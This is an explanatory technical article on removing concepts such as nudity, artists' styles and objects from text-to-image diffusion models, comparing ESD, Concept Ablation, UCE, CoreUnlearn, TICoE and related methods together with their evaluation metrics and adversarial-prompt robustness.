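# Removing harmful concepts from text-to-image models: Forget-Me-Not, DoCo, ConceptPrune, AdvUnlearn and related methods

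## How image generators work and how the removal of a concept is measured

Concept erasure, also known as concept unlearning, is the practice of changing a trained text-to-image model so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train such models on billions of captioned images from the web, including pornography, gore, photographs of private people and the work of living artists, and the models learn to draw all of these. To remove a target concept, such as nudity or the style of Van Gogh, a developer alters the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) until prompts for that concept stop producing it. Many methods also use an anchor concept, a harmless concept that the model should draw in place of the target, such as "cat" for "Grumpy Cat". The model should still draw everything else as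 it did before, and the degree to which it does is called retention.

Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion, whose developers published its weights in August 2022. Forget-Me-Not weakens the link between a concept's name and the image. DoCo trains the model until a second network cannot distinguish its outputs for the unwanted concept from its outputs for a replacement, called the anchor. ConceptPrune sets selected weights to zero, and AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder, the part of the model that processes the prompt.

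### From prompt to picture

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion into a text encoder, an image autoencoder and a U-Net. The text encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to place images and their captions close together in a shared vector space. The encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, c, with roughly one vector per word.

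Stable Diffusion generates an image as a small grid, called the latent image, and then converts it to pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) described the method behind it in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They first trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses an image into a latent image and a decoder network that turns the latent image back into pixels. Stable Diffusion shrinks each side eightfold, so an image 512 pixels across becomes a grid 64 cells across. Working on the smaller grid takes much less computing, and the decoder has to run only once, at the end.

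Training consists of spoiling latent images with noise and teaching the U-Net to find the noise. Let x_0 be the clean latent image and ε a grid of random numbers from a normal distribution. The noisy latent at step t is

x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. At α_t = 0.81 the mixture is 0.9 of the image plus about 0.44 of the noise. At α_t = 0.01 it is 0.1 of the image plus 0.995 of the noise, which to a human eye is static. The U-Net receives the noisy latent, the prompt vectors and the step number, and outputs a guess at the noise, ε_θ(x_t, c, t), where θ stands for its weights. The training loss is the squared error of that guess, averaged over images, captions, steps and draws of noise:

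L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖² ]

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, uses the U-Net to predict the noise, removes a little of the predicted noise and repeats, often 50 times. A concept such as nudity exists only as a tendency in these predictions, not as a separate entry that someone could delete. Most erasure methods therefore change what the U-Net predicts when the concept is in the prompt.

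The prompt reaches the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. As the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes them, these layers sit at several resolutions of the network and let each location in the image attend to the relevant parts of the prompt. The formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

with Q = W_Q · φ(x_t), K = W_K · c and V = W_V · c. Here φ(x_t) is the U-Net's working representation of the latent image, d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the three W matrices are weights. Each location produces a query and each word produces a key and a value. The layer multiplies queries with keys, and the softmax turns the products into shares that add up to 1. A location where an ear is forming might give 0.7 of its attention to "cat" and 0.2 to "grumpy", and it then receives the words' values mixed in those proportions.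 The shares that one word gets across the whole grid form that word's attention map.

Other layers contribute to the image without using the prompt's words directly. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The cross-attention layers contributed to the car when the word was present, while the self-attention layers, in which image locations attend to each other, contributed in both cases. Changing cross-attention can therefore break the link between a concept's name and its appearance, but the model may still be able to generate that appearance through other layers.

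A feed-forward layer follows the attention layers and processes each location separately. It expands the location's vector into a larger set of values, passes them through a nonlinear function that pushes many of them towards zero, and compresses the result. Each intermediate value, or neuron, responds to some pattern, and ConceptPrune looks for concepts among these neurons.

The last piece is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they dropped the conditioning information (here, the prompt) at random, so that one network learned to guess the noise both with it and without it. At generation time the program asks for both guesses and exaggerates the difference:

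ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t, ∅, t) + s · [ ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅, t) ]

where ∅ is the empty prompt and s the guidance scale. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) spells out the settings: at 0 the model ignores the prompt, at 1 it follows its ordinary prompted guess, and above 1 it also moves away from the unprompted one. Stable Diffusion users commonly set s to 7.5. If the guess for some cell is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the program uses 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. The result is pictures that fit the prompt better, at some cost in variety. The bracketed difference amounts to the direction in which a prompt pulls the picture, and several erasure methods rest on reversing its sign.

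### Why developers change the weights at all

A developer could also filter the data before training. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed explicit images from the training set and trained again, which took 150,000 GPU-hours according to Gandikota and colleagues. On the same 4,703 test prompts, a nudity detector still found exposed body parts in 417 images from version 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Users also complained that image quality had dropped. A filter can only remove what it recognises, and Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Concepts in Diffusion Model via Concept Domain Correction*, point out that an artist's style is hard for a detector to recognise. A developer who discovers a problem after training has to retrain the model from scratch. An advantage of filtering is that publishing the weights does not undo it, since there is no separate part for a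 user to switch off.

Checking finished images takes far less computation. The first Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker, a classifier that withholds images it considers unsafe, which requires one extra classifier run per image. This may be adequate on a company's own servers if the classifier is good enough, but once the code and weights are public, a user can remove the checker. In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues went to lexica.art, a public image site, and tried prompts whose images they knew the checker would withhold. The site generated the images, apparently without restriction. The underlying problem, according to *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), is that a filter leaves the model's knowledge unchanged.

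Schramowski and colleagues proposed SLD, which steers the picture while it forms. At every step, the U-Net makes a third noise guess, based on a text that lists unwanted things such as violence, nudity and cruelty. Wherever the user's prompt might lead towards those things, SLD pushes the combined guess away from them, and elsewhere it does nothing. It can also skip the first few steps to preserve the composition. SLD needs three guesses per step, while ordinary guidance needs two. Its strongest setting cut the share of inappropriate images from 39% to 9%. A standard measure of image quality got worse, though people who compared the pictures rated most of SLD's as equal or better. SAFREE, a later steering method, also adjusts the prompt vectors. Both methods are part of the code that runs the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

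Editing the weights takes little compute, and every copy of the edited file includes the change. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), a comparison of erasure methods, puts fine-tuning at about one GPU-hour per concept, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a direct edit that takes less than 15 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5. However, someone who holds the weights can train them further or use them to search for prompts that still produce the erased concept. Gandikota and colleagues were therefore optimistic in concluding that erasure makes a model safe to distribute because even a user with the weights cannot easily get around it.

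### What a study has to show

A study of concept erasure needs to measure whether the concept is gone under ordinary prompts, whether it stays gone under adversarial prompts (prompts deliberately altered to bring it back), and whether the model can still generate everything else.

None of the three measures is enough alone. A model that produced a grey square for every prompt would never show nudity, even under adversarial prompts, but it would be useless. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced AdvUnlearn, reports something close to this when ESD, the erasure method of Gandikota's group, is applied to the text encoder instead of the U-Net. Adversarial prompts succeeded 3.52% of the time, against 73.24% for ordinary ESD, but FID, a distance from real photographs that should be low,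 rose from 18.18 to 59.10.

Measures with similar names can have opposite meanings. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) defines an "erasure rate" as the share of images in which the concept is absent, so a high rate is good for the target concept. Kim and Qi define an "erasure success rate" as the share of images in which a classifier still finds the concept, so a low rate is good despite the name.

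### The shared prompts

The usual test set for unsafe content is Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), which Schramowski and colleagues built by searching lexica.art for 26 keywords and collecting the prompts behind up to 250 images for each. After removing duplicates, they had 4,703 prompts written by real users, covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Only 1.5% of the prompts have toxic wording, so a list of banned words would let nearly all of them through, but plain Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate images 34% to 52% of the time, depending on the category. I2P is a limited test of nudity removal because most of its categories are not about nudity and no prompt is guaranteed to produce an inappropriate image.

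Retention tests mostly use captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with one-sentence descriptions written by people. Gandikota and colleagues generated images from 30,000 of these captions, and Zhang and colleagues from 10,000.

For objects, researchers use Imagenette, ten easily recognised classes from the ImageNet photo collection: church, parachute, golf ball, French horn, chain saw, cassette player, gas pump, garbage truck, English springer (a dog breed) and tench (a fish). One experiment can test both erasure and retention, because after removing "church" researchers can check the other nine classes. Prompts differ between papers. Gandikota's group generated 500 images per class from one plain sentence. Zhang's group had GPT-4 write 50 prompts per class and used only prompts from which the unedited model drew the object.

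Four adversarial tests recur throughout the research. All four measure how often the erased concept appears in the resulting images, but they differ in what the attacker can access. UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D require access to the diffusion model, while Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion require only a text encoder. Kim and Qi remark that attackers rarely have access to the diffusion model in the real world, which is true when a company offers the model only through its own interface. When the weights are public, anyone who downloads them has full access, so UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D are the more relevant tests for those models.

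### Deciding whether the concept is there

Tens of thousands of images are too many to check by hand, so a program decides whether each one shows the target concept. For nudity, that program is usually NudeNet, which detects body parts in an image and gives each detection a confidence between 0 and 1. Researchers choose the confidence threshold and which body parts count as nudity. The 796 images flagged for Stable Diffusion 1.4 amount to 17% of the I2P prompts, and the 417 for version 2.0 amount to 9%.

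The confidence threshold and the body parts counted vary a lot between papers. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* counts any exposed body part detected with confidence above 0.45. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.7 and counts only the anus, female breasts, and male and female genitalia. Schramowski's group, who built I2P, counted only exposed genitalia.

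Whether a method appears to work can depend on which body parts are counted. *ScaleErasure* (2026) lists NudeNet's detections by body part for a different type of image generator. The unedited model produced 1,042 detections on I2P, including 485 armpits, 195 bellies and 31 feet. Only 286 detections fell under the four strict labels. UCE, a method that edits cross-attention weights directly, lowered the total by 38%, to 646, but raised the count under the four strict labels by 14%, to 326.

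The detector also misses nudity and raises false alarms. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) describes a manual check of 1,800 NudeNet detections that found both kinds of error, with low accuracy even under lenient marking. Newer image generators seem to make the false alarms worse. *TEA* (2026) compares two detectors on the same images from FLUX.1-dev, a newer and more photorealistic model, before any erasure. On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.90% of the images, while LlavaGuard, a model that judges a whole image against a written safety policy, flagged 11.50%. On the P4D prompts, the figures were 58.68% and 20.66%. LlavaGuard does not flag bare skin on a clothed person, which probably accounts for much of the gap, though it may also miss images it should flag.

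Some recent papers have therefore built stricter rules. *VisualErase* (2026) combines LlavaGuard's answers to two questions with NudeNet's confidence, and checks the rule on 83 images labelled by people. The rule raised no false alarms among the 64 harmless images but missed 4 of the 19 explicit ones, so its errors make an erasure method look more effective than it is. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) instead uses a general vision-language model to choose one of four labels, including "not relevant". That label is useful because, with NudeNet alone, a picture of a brick wall counts as a success whatever the prompt was.

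Objects and styles need other classifiers. The standard one for Imagenette objects is ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet, and an object counts as present if it is the network's top prediction. For art, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* counts a style as present if the artist's label is among the classifier's top ten predictions, a much looser test. A drop in these scores is less informative if the classifier rarely recognised the concept before erasure. In the ESD experiments, ResNet-50 recognised only 15.6% of the unedited model's cassette players, so the drop to 0.6% after erasure is much weaker evidence of removal than the drop for French horns, from 99.6% to 0.4%.

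### Attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of adversarial prompts for which the removed concept appears, so a lower ASR means a better defence. Zhang and colleagues report an ASR of 6% for AdvUnlearn on "church", which means the model generated churches for three of the 50 test prompts.

An ASR describes a model and an attack together. The same AdvUnlearn model with nudity removed scored 3.52% under the weakest test in that paper, 21.13% under UnlearnDiffAtk and 39.44% under a test that may bypass the text prompt and feed vectors directly into the model. The highest figure is about eleven times the lowest, so no single one describes the model's robustness. An ASR is best read as a lower bound, because an attacker with more access or patience may succeed more often, and no finite test can rule that out. Errors in the detector used to count successes also affect every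 ASR.

### FID, CLIP score and CLIP accuracy

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, is the usual measure of general image quality. A network called Inception converts each image into a vector of features. One then summarises the real images by the mean μ and covariance A of their vectors, and the generated ones by ν and B. As Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, write it,

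FID = ‖μ − ν‖² + Tr(A) + Tr(B) − 2 Tr( (A^½ B A^½)^½ )

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature this shrinks to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Real images with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, against generated ones with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, give 1 + 1 = 2. In practice Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores around 14 to 17 on COCO.

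FID depends on the number of images used to compute it. Chen and colleagues proved that the bias of the usual estimate can grow with the square of the number of features divided by the number of images, and they cite a constructed case in which FID estimates from even 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) compares the training and test photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. Both sets come from the same source, so their distance should be about zero, but the FID with 10,000 images was 8.1. The same paper warns that there is no particular reason to expect the bias to be equal for all models in a table, so it may not cancel out when they are compared.

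A better FID does not always mean better pictures. *FLD+* (2024) shows two clearly different distributions with an FID of exactly 0, because their means and covariances agree. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) notes that using more computation on each sample makes images visibly sharper but worsens FID on COCO. In erasure research, ESD with nudity removed scored 13.68, better than the 14.50 of the model it started from. Gandikota's group suggest that this is because COCO contains no nudity, which is plausible, but it would mean that the erasure itself partly improves the score. They also measured 25.29 for SLD's strongest setting, while SLD's own paper reports 18.76, so comparing FIDs across papers is unreliable.

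For erasure, though, the biggest weakness of FID is probably that it averages over everyday scenes. Removing Van Gogh's style could ruin the model's ability to reproduce every other Impressionist's style, yet the FID score on COCO would hardly change. Kim and Qi list such damage among the things neglected in existing evaluations.

The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. If the text vector is (1, 0) and the image vector is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.6. Real scores are lower and lie close together, so a drop of 0.02 can be serious. In Zhang and colleagues' nudity experiments, the unedited model scored 0.311 and the worst erased model 0.287, but that erased model had twice the FID and visibly poorer images. The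 scale also differs between papers, presumably because they use different versions of CLIP. Gandikota's group report 0.1592 for the same Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 0.1561 for the real COCO photographs. The generated images thus scored higher than the photographs that people wrote the captions for, which suggests that small differences near the top of the range mean very little.

CLIP accuracy uses the same similarity to make a forced choice between two captions, and Wu and colleagues report it for DoCo alongside the CLIP score and FID. Each image is matched to the closer of two captions, one naming the target concept and the other naming the anchor. If a model with "Grumpy Cat" removed generates 200 images from Grumpy Cat prompts, and 30 of them are closer to "Grumpy Cat" than to "cat", the accuracy is 15%. Lower is better for an erased concept, and higher is better for concepts that should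 survive. The weakness of this measure is that every image is matched to one of the two captions, even if it shows a sofa, and that a similarity of 0.251 against 0.250 counts as much as a wide margin.

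## Retraining or editing the image network: ESD, Concept Ablation, UCE and their successors

ESD and Concept Ablation both appeared in March 2023, and UCE followed in August. Later papers on concept erasure nearly always compare their method with at least one of these three. All three change how the U-Net responds to prompts for the target concept, and they differ mainly in the new response. ESD trains the U-Net to steer away from the concept, while Concept Ablation trains it to respond as it would to an anchor concept. UCE also uses an anchor but calculates the new weights directly, without training.

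### ESD

ESD stands for Erased Stable Diffusion. It needs a short description of the concept, such as "Van Gogh", and no images. Its training target is the classifier-free guidance formula with the sign reversed. Where guidance adds s times the difference that a prompt makes to the noise guess, Gandikota and colleagues subtract η times that difference:

target = ε_θ*(x_t, ∅, t) − η · [ ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, ∅, t) ]

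where c is the concept to remove, θ* stands for the original weights, which stay fixed, and η sets the strength of the erasure.

The final version of the paper derives this target from probabilities. The aim is a new model under which the probability of an image x is proportional to

P(x) / P(c|x)^η

so that an image becomes less likely the more clearly it shows the concept. By Bayes' rule, P(c|x) = P(x|c) · P(c) / P(x). Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to x removes P(c), which does not depend on x, and leaves

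∇log P(x) − η · [ ∇log P(x|c) − ∇log P(x) ]

In a diffusion model, each of these gradients equals the corresponding noise prediction times the same negative factor, so replacing the gradients with the noise predictions gives the training target.

Suppose a noise guess were just two numbers. The original model guesses (0.2, 0.5) for the empty prompt and (0.6, 0.3) for "Van Gogh", so the direction towards Van Gogh is (0.4, −0.2). With η = 1 the target is (0.2, 0.5) − (0.4, −0.2) = (−0.2, 0.7). With η = 3 it is (−1.0, 1.1). Guidance magnifies this reversal when someone uses the model, so turning it up pushes the picture further from Van Gogh. At the usual scale of 7.5, the original model's guided guess for "Van Gogh" is (3.2, −1.0). The guided guess of the model edited with η = 1 is (−2.8, 2.0), if its guess for the empty prompt has not changed.

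At each training step, the new model partly generates an image from the concept's name, which supplies x_t. The program combines the frozen original's two predictions into the target, then adjusts the new model's weights to reduce the squared distance between its prediction for "Van Gogh" and that target. Gandikota's group ran 1,000 such steps with one image each.

The effect of ESD depends on which weights it trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net. When Gandikota and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, other artists' styles also lost some of their features, while ESD-x left those styles almost unchanged. They recommend ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for nudity, because many I2P prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it. Later papers use these names inconsistently, so a row labelled "ESD" in a results table can refer to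 quite different models. For instance, *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes ESD-u as training all parameters.

For styles, the original evidence includes a user study of four modern artists and one illustrated series. Participants rated how closely images resembled the artist's real work on a scale from 1 to 5. ESD-x removed the styles better than SLD or negative prompting, where the user lists the artist's name as something to avoid during generation. Participants also gave fairly high ratings to real art by similar artists. Gandikota's group concluded that style is highly subjective, which probably limits how much any automatic style classifier can establish. On nudity, the group claimed in the paper's abstract that ESD performs on a par with SLD and with filtering the training data, but in a later poster Gandikota and colleagues claimed that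 it removes more than either.

ESD's loss does nothing to protect other concepts, and *CRCE* (2025) criticises the method for ignoring how the target concept relates to its neighbours. AdvUnlearn combined ESD's training target with adversarial training and a penalty for changes on harmless prompts.

### Concept Ablation

Training a model to move away from a concept doesn't specify what it should draw instead. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let the developer choose the replacement, called an anchor. For example, "R2D2" becomes "robot", and a Van Gogh becomes an ordinary painting. They first tried maximising the ordinary training loss on pictures of the target, but the model gradually began to produce noise. It also drew related concepts less faithfully, such as BB8, another robot from the same films, after training against R2D2.

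Formally, Concept Ablation minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the original model's images for the anchor and the new model's images for the target. For a diffusion model this reduces to matching noise guesses:

L = E[ w_t · ‖ sg( ε_θ(x_t, a, t) ) − ε_θ(x_t, c, t) ‖ ]

Here c is a target prompt, such as "photo of a Grumpy Cat", and a is the same prompt with the anchor, "photo of a cat". The noisy image x_t is made from a picture that the original model generated for the anchor prompt, and w_t is the weight given to step t. The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the prediction for "cat" as fixed and changes only the prediction for "Grumpy Cat". Strictly, the fixed prediction should come from the original model, but taking it from the model being trained avoids keeping a second large network in memory.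 This assumes that the prediction for "cat" hardly changes during training. Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", training could change that prediction too, so Kumari and colleagues add the ordinary training loss on cat pictures to keep it stable.

Using an anchor requires a much smaller change than ESD does. If the network's prediction is (0.6, 0.3) for the concept being removed and (0.5, 0.35) for a good anchor, training moves the first prediction by 0.11. ESD would move it by 0.89, to (−0.2, 0.7). A smaller change should in principle do less harm to everything else that depends on the same weights.

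Kumari and colleagues also tried a simpler variant, which pairs the prompt "photo of a Grumpy Cat" with pictures of random cats and applies the ordinary training loss. It trained more slowly and performed no better, sometimes worse. *Unmasking the Veil* (2024), a reproduction study, found the same.

The method takes about five minutes per concept. For each character, ChatGPT wrote 200 prompts about the anchor, and the original model generated 1,000 images from them. The experiments covered four characters, four artists' styles and eight memorised images, which are training pictures that the model reproduces almost exactly. The most striking results were for memorised images, where the edit reduced the average share of near-copies among images generated from the eight prompts from 60.1% to 0.3%. For one prompt about a video game trailer, the rate fell from 100% to zero. Copying is easier to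 measure than style because a program can compare each output with one known picture.

Kumari and colleagues found that after they removed Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his *Starry Night*, and Monet's style sometimes deteriorated. Training only the vector for the concept's name worked well only when the name was spelled correctly, whereas training the cross-attention layers also worked with small spelling errors. They also warned that a user with the weights could train the concept back in.

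### UCE

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, kept the idea of an anchor and dropped the training. Their method, UCE, relies on the fact that cross-attention computes its keys and values from the prompt by plain matrix multiplication. If the matrices give "Van Gogh" the keys and values that "art" used to have, the rest of the U-Net receives almost the same input as it would for "art". The developer lists the concepts to edit, with vectors c_i and anchors a_i, and the concepts to preserve, with vectors p_j. UCE then looks for the matrix W that minimises

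Σ_i ‖ W c_i − W_old a_i ‖² + Σ_j ‖ W p_j − W_old p_j ‖²

The first sum moves each target to its anchor, and the second keeps the preserved concepts where they were. Both sums are quadratic in W, so the minimum is where the derivative is zero, and ordinary algebra gives

W = ( Σ_i W_old a_i c_iᵀ + Σ_j W_old p_j p_jᵀ ) · ( Σ_i c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_j p_j p_jᵀ )⁻¹

The calculation uses no images, noise or repeated updates. A prompt vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 entries, so the matrix to invert is 768 by 768, and a computer can invert it in well under a second. The matrix depends only on the text, so the same inverse works for every cross-attention layer. The whole edit takes seconds, and the UCE paper gives an upper limit of one minute.

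A two-dimensional example shows how the edit works and how it can damage other concepts. Let W_old leave every vector unchanged. The target is (1, 0), its anchor is (0.8, 0.6) and the preserved concept is (0, 1). The formula gives a matrix with rows (0.8, 0) and (0.6, 1), which sends the target exactly to its anchor and leaves the preserved concept unchanged. But a third concept at (0.7, 0.7), which is not in the preserved set, moves to (0.56, 1.12). A concept whose vector overlaps with the target's also changes unless the developer adds it to the preserved set.

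The anchor is a general word such as "art" for a style, and the empty prompt for nudity. UCE can also adjust how often the model shows people in a given profession as men or women, and it can make all of these edits at once. Its main claimed advantage was the number of concepts it could handle. With 100 artists removed, the CLIP score on COCO (multiplied by 100 here) fell from 31.32 to 30.08, and FID rose from 14.49 to 15.09. With 500 removed, the CLIP score was 21.06 and FID was 72.40, so the model was largely ruined.

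On the Imagenette objects, UCE reduced the average share of images in which ResNet-50 recognised the erased object from 78.2% to 2.6%. ESD-u reduced it to 12.6%, and still drew recognisable churches 54.2% of the time after "church" was erased. Accuracy on the other nine objects was 79.8% for UCE and 63.2% for ESD-u, even though UCE had no list of concepts to preserve. ESD-u was better at removing nudity. Gandikota and colleagues found that it reduced detections on I2P by 64%, compared with 49% for UCE. This is consistent with UCE editing only the layers that connect the prompt's words to the image, since many I2P prompts never mention nudity.

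Other groups report mixed results on how well UCE preserves other concepts. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), UCE removed objects most thoroughly but preserved other objects least well, while ESD removed the least. In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) removed the video game character Mario and had an AI judge score how well each model still drew other characters. UCE scored 94.8% and ESD 72.2%. The two methods scored almost the same when ten celebrities were removed. UCE's lead in its own paper is probably due in part to the comparison with ESD-u, the ESD variant that does more damage to other concepts.

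*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works with any model whose cross-attention uses linear projections. Researchers are still refining the method. *Empty SPACE*, for example, repeats the direct calculation several times to produce a sparse matrix, in which many weights are zero.

### SPM and MACE

SPM, from *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a tiny add-on for each concept. The add-on is one-dimensional, meaning that in each layer it measures the input along a single direction and adds a correction along another. During training, latent anchoring penalises changes to other concepts. SPM targets objects, styles, nudity and memorised images. Its developers combined add-ons to remove 20 concepts at once, and moved them to other versions of Stable Diffusion without retraining. However, when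 the weights are public, a user can leave out an add-on that comes as a separate file.

*MACE* (2024) is designed to remove up to 100 concepts at once, including objects, celebrities, styles and explicit content. Unlike UCE, it addresses the way the text encoder mixes information between words. In "a photo of Grumpy Cat", for example, the vectors for the other words also carry traces of the cat. MACE first clears those traces with a direct calculation like UCE's. It then generates eight images of each concept and trains a LoRA, a compact set of changes to the weight matrices, to suppress attention from the concept's region of the image to its name. The training concentrates on some noise levels to avoid disturbing the whole generation process. A second direct calculation merges all the LoRAs into one set of weights. According to the paper, the gains tend to be small when removing only a few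 concepts, or many concepts whose names share no words. Training separately for each concept also means that MACE takes much more computation than UCE.

### Varied prompts

ESD and UCE usually identify a concept by a single name or short phrase. Pham and colleagues tested whether vectors near those for such a phrase also produce the concept. They added random noise to the vectors for "a photo of Church" and gave the result to unedited Stable Diffusion. At a noise ratio of 0.3, "church" was still among ResNet-50's top five predictions for 91% of the images. For cassette players, the figure was 74%. An edit that changes the model's response only to the original vectors may therefore leave many nearby vectors that still produce the concept.

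Their remedy for ESD is to train on pairs that share a context. The model learns to respond to "Henry Cavill waving", for example, as the original responds to the same phrase with a neutral anchor in place of the actor's name:

L = E[ ‖ ε_θ(x_t, k + c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, k + a, t) ‖² ]

where k is the context, c the target and a the anchor. Because "waving" appears on both sides, the loss gives the model no reason to forget waving. This pairing seems to be what matters. When Pham and colleagues merely added varied prompts to ESD, without matching contexts in the anchor, erasure of "garbage truck" improved, but the preservation rate for other objects dropped from 65.2% to 56.6%. With paired contexts it rose to 77.5%.

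UCE needs a different version because it works on prompt vectors and uses no images. Pham and colleagues blend the vectors of the target's name, weighted at 99.9%, with those of related phrases such as "a man" or "an actor". They also add the related phrases to the list of concepts to preserve.

On the I2P prompts, the unedited model produced 743 nudity detections. ESD lowered the count to 377, and ESD with varied prompts lowered it to 212. UCE lowered it to 253, and its blended version to 196. Varying the prompts clearly improved ESD. Detections of female breasts and genitalia fell from 147 to 81, about the same proportion as the total, and the CLIP score rose slightly, from 30.82 to 31.06.

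The improvement for UCE is much less convincing. Total detections fell by 57, but armpits, bellies and feet account for the entire net drop. Among the other labels, genitalia fell from 27 to 10, while female breasts rose from 56 to 62 and male breasts from 10 to 22. The CLIP score dropped from 31.27 to 29.30, a larger loss than UCE had in its own paper after removing 100 artists. After both versions had removed Mario, the blended one also drew him more recognisably than plain UCE did. Varied prompts therefore clearly help ESD, but may not be worth the trade-off for UCE.

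### Removing only part of the concept

Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026) argue in *CoreUnlearn* that a larger distance between the old response and the new one means more damage to the rest of the model, and that a badly chosen anchor makes this distance larger than necessary. CoreUnlearn therefore uses no anchor. It takes the difference between the noise predictions with and without the target prompt, the same difference that ESD reverses, and changes only the part that identifies the concept.

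To find that part, a small network learns to split the difference into four components that add up to the whole. Zhao and colleagues repeat the guess once with a different noise image and once with a slightly altered prompt vector. They train the network so that two components stay the same when the noise image changes and two stay the same when the prompt changes, with one component in both groups. The part they want is the component that depends on the prompt but not on the noise image, as expected for "church" if the model can draw it in any layout. The second stage trains the cross-attention weights to push this component away from its original value while holding the other three in place. It stops when the component has moved by 3% of the length of the whole difference. In the two-number example, this would be a shift of about 0.013, compared with 0.89 for ESD.

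Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on Imagenette objects, training or editing only attention weights. They added the same term to every method, which keeps the response to the empty prompt unchanged.

| Method | Erased object still recognised | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| ESD | 15.2% | 83.8% |
| Concept Ablation | 7.24% | 82.9% |
| UCE | 1.94% | 76.8% |
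| CoreUnlearn | 9.42% | 87.8% |

CoreUnlearn removed slightly less of the target concept than Concept Ablation but kept noticeably more of the other content. Its lead was much smaller for styles, where it scored 7.85% and 95.6%, against 6.98% and 94.3% for ESD. For nudity, it needed twice the permitted shift to reduce detections from 815 to 80, close to UCE's 97, and kept about half a percentage point more accuracy on other content than UCE. Differences this small could come from chance.

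The explanation for the gain is also less certain than the gain itself. When Zhao and colleagues pushed away each of the four components in turn, recognition of the target dropped every time, though pushing away one of them erased it less completely. If the concept sat in a single component, disturbing the others should have had little effect. The small, capped change may account for most of the gain. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that CoreUnlearn remains vulnerable to adversarial prompts, an obvious weakness of such a shallow edit.

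### Adding images to the text

Text can also be a poor guide to what a picture will show. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), which introduced Co-Erasing, gives "rhodesian" and "birth" as words that can trigger explicit content although neither means nudity. Co-Erasing therefore erases a concept using pictures of it as well as its name. This risks making the model unlearn other things in those pictures, such as a shape or a pose.

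In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this with TICoE, which keeps ESD's reversed guidance as the target but changes its inputs. Instead of a single name, TICoE uses a random blend of prompts written by GPT-5, such as "gothic church" and "church tower". The weights in the blend are never negative and always add up to 1, so the result stays between the original prompts and remains meaningful. The noisy image comes from a picture of the concept that the original model generated, and a small network adds features from that picture at three sizes. Li and colleagues expect these features to help the model distinguish the object from things that only resemble it.

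Li and colleagues tested the removal of "gun" with ordinary prompts and two adversarial tests. ESD still drew guns for 2% of ordinary prompts, 20% under UnlearnDiffAtk and 47% under P4D. The corresponding figures were 8%, 36% and 8% for UCE; 0%, 10% and 15% for Co-Erasing; and 0%, 2% and 4% for TICoE. To check retention, they chose objects that resemble a gun or appear in similar settings. The unedited model drew a recognisable camera 92.5% of the time. After guns were removed, the rate was 92.1% with TICoE, 87.3% with UCE, 68.3% with ESD and 39.7% with Co-Erasing. So the risk with images is real, but TICoE seems to have largely avoided it in this case.

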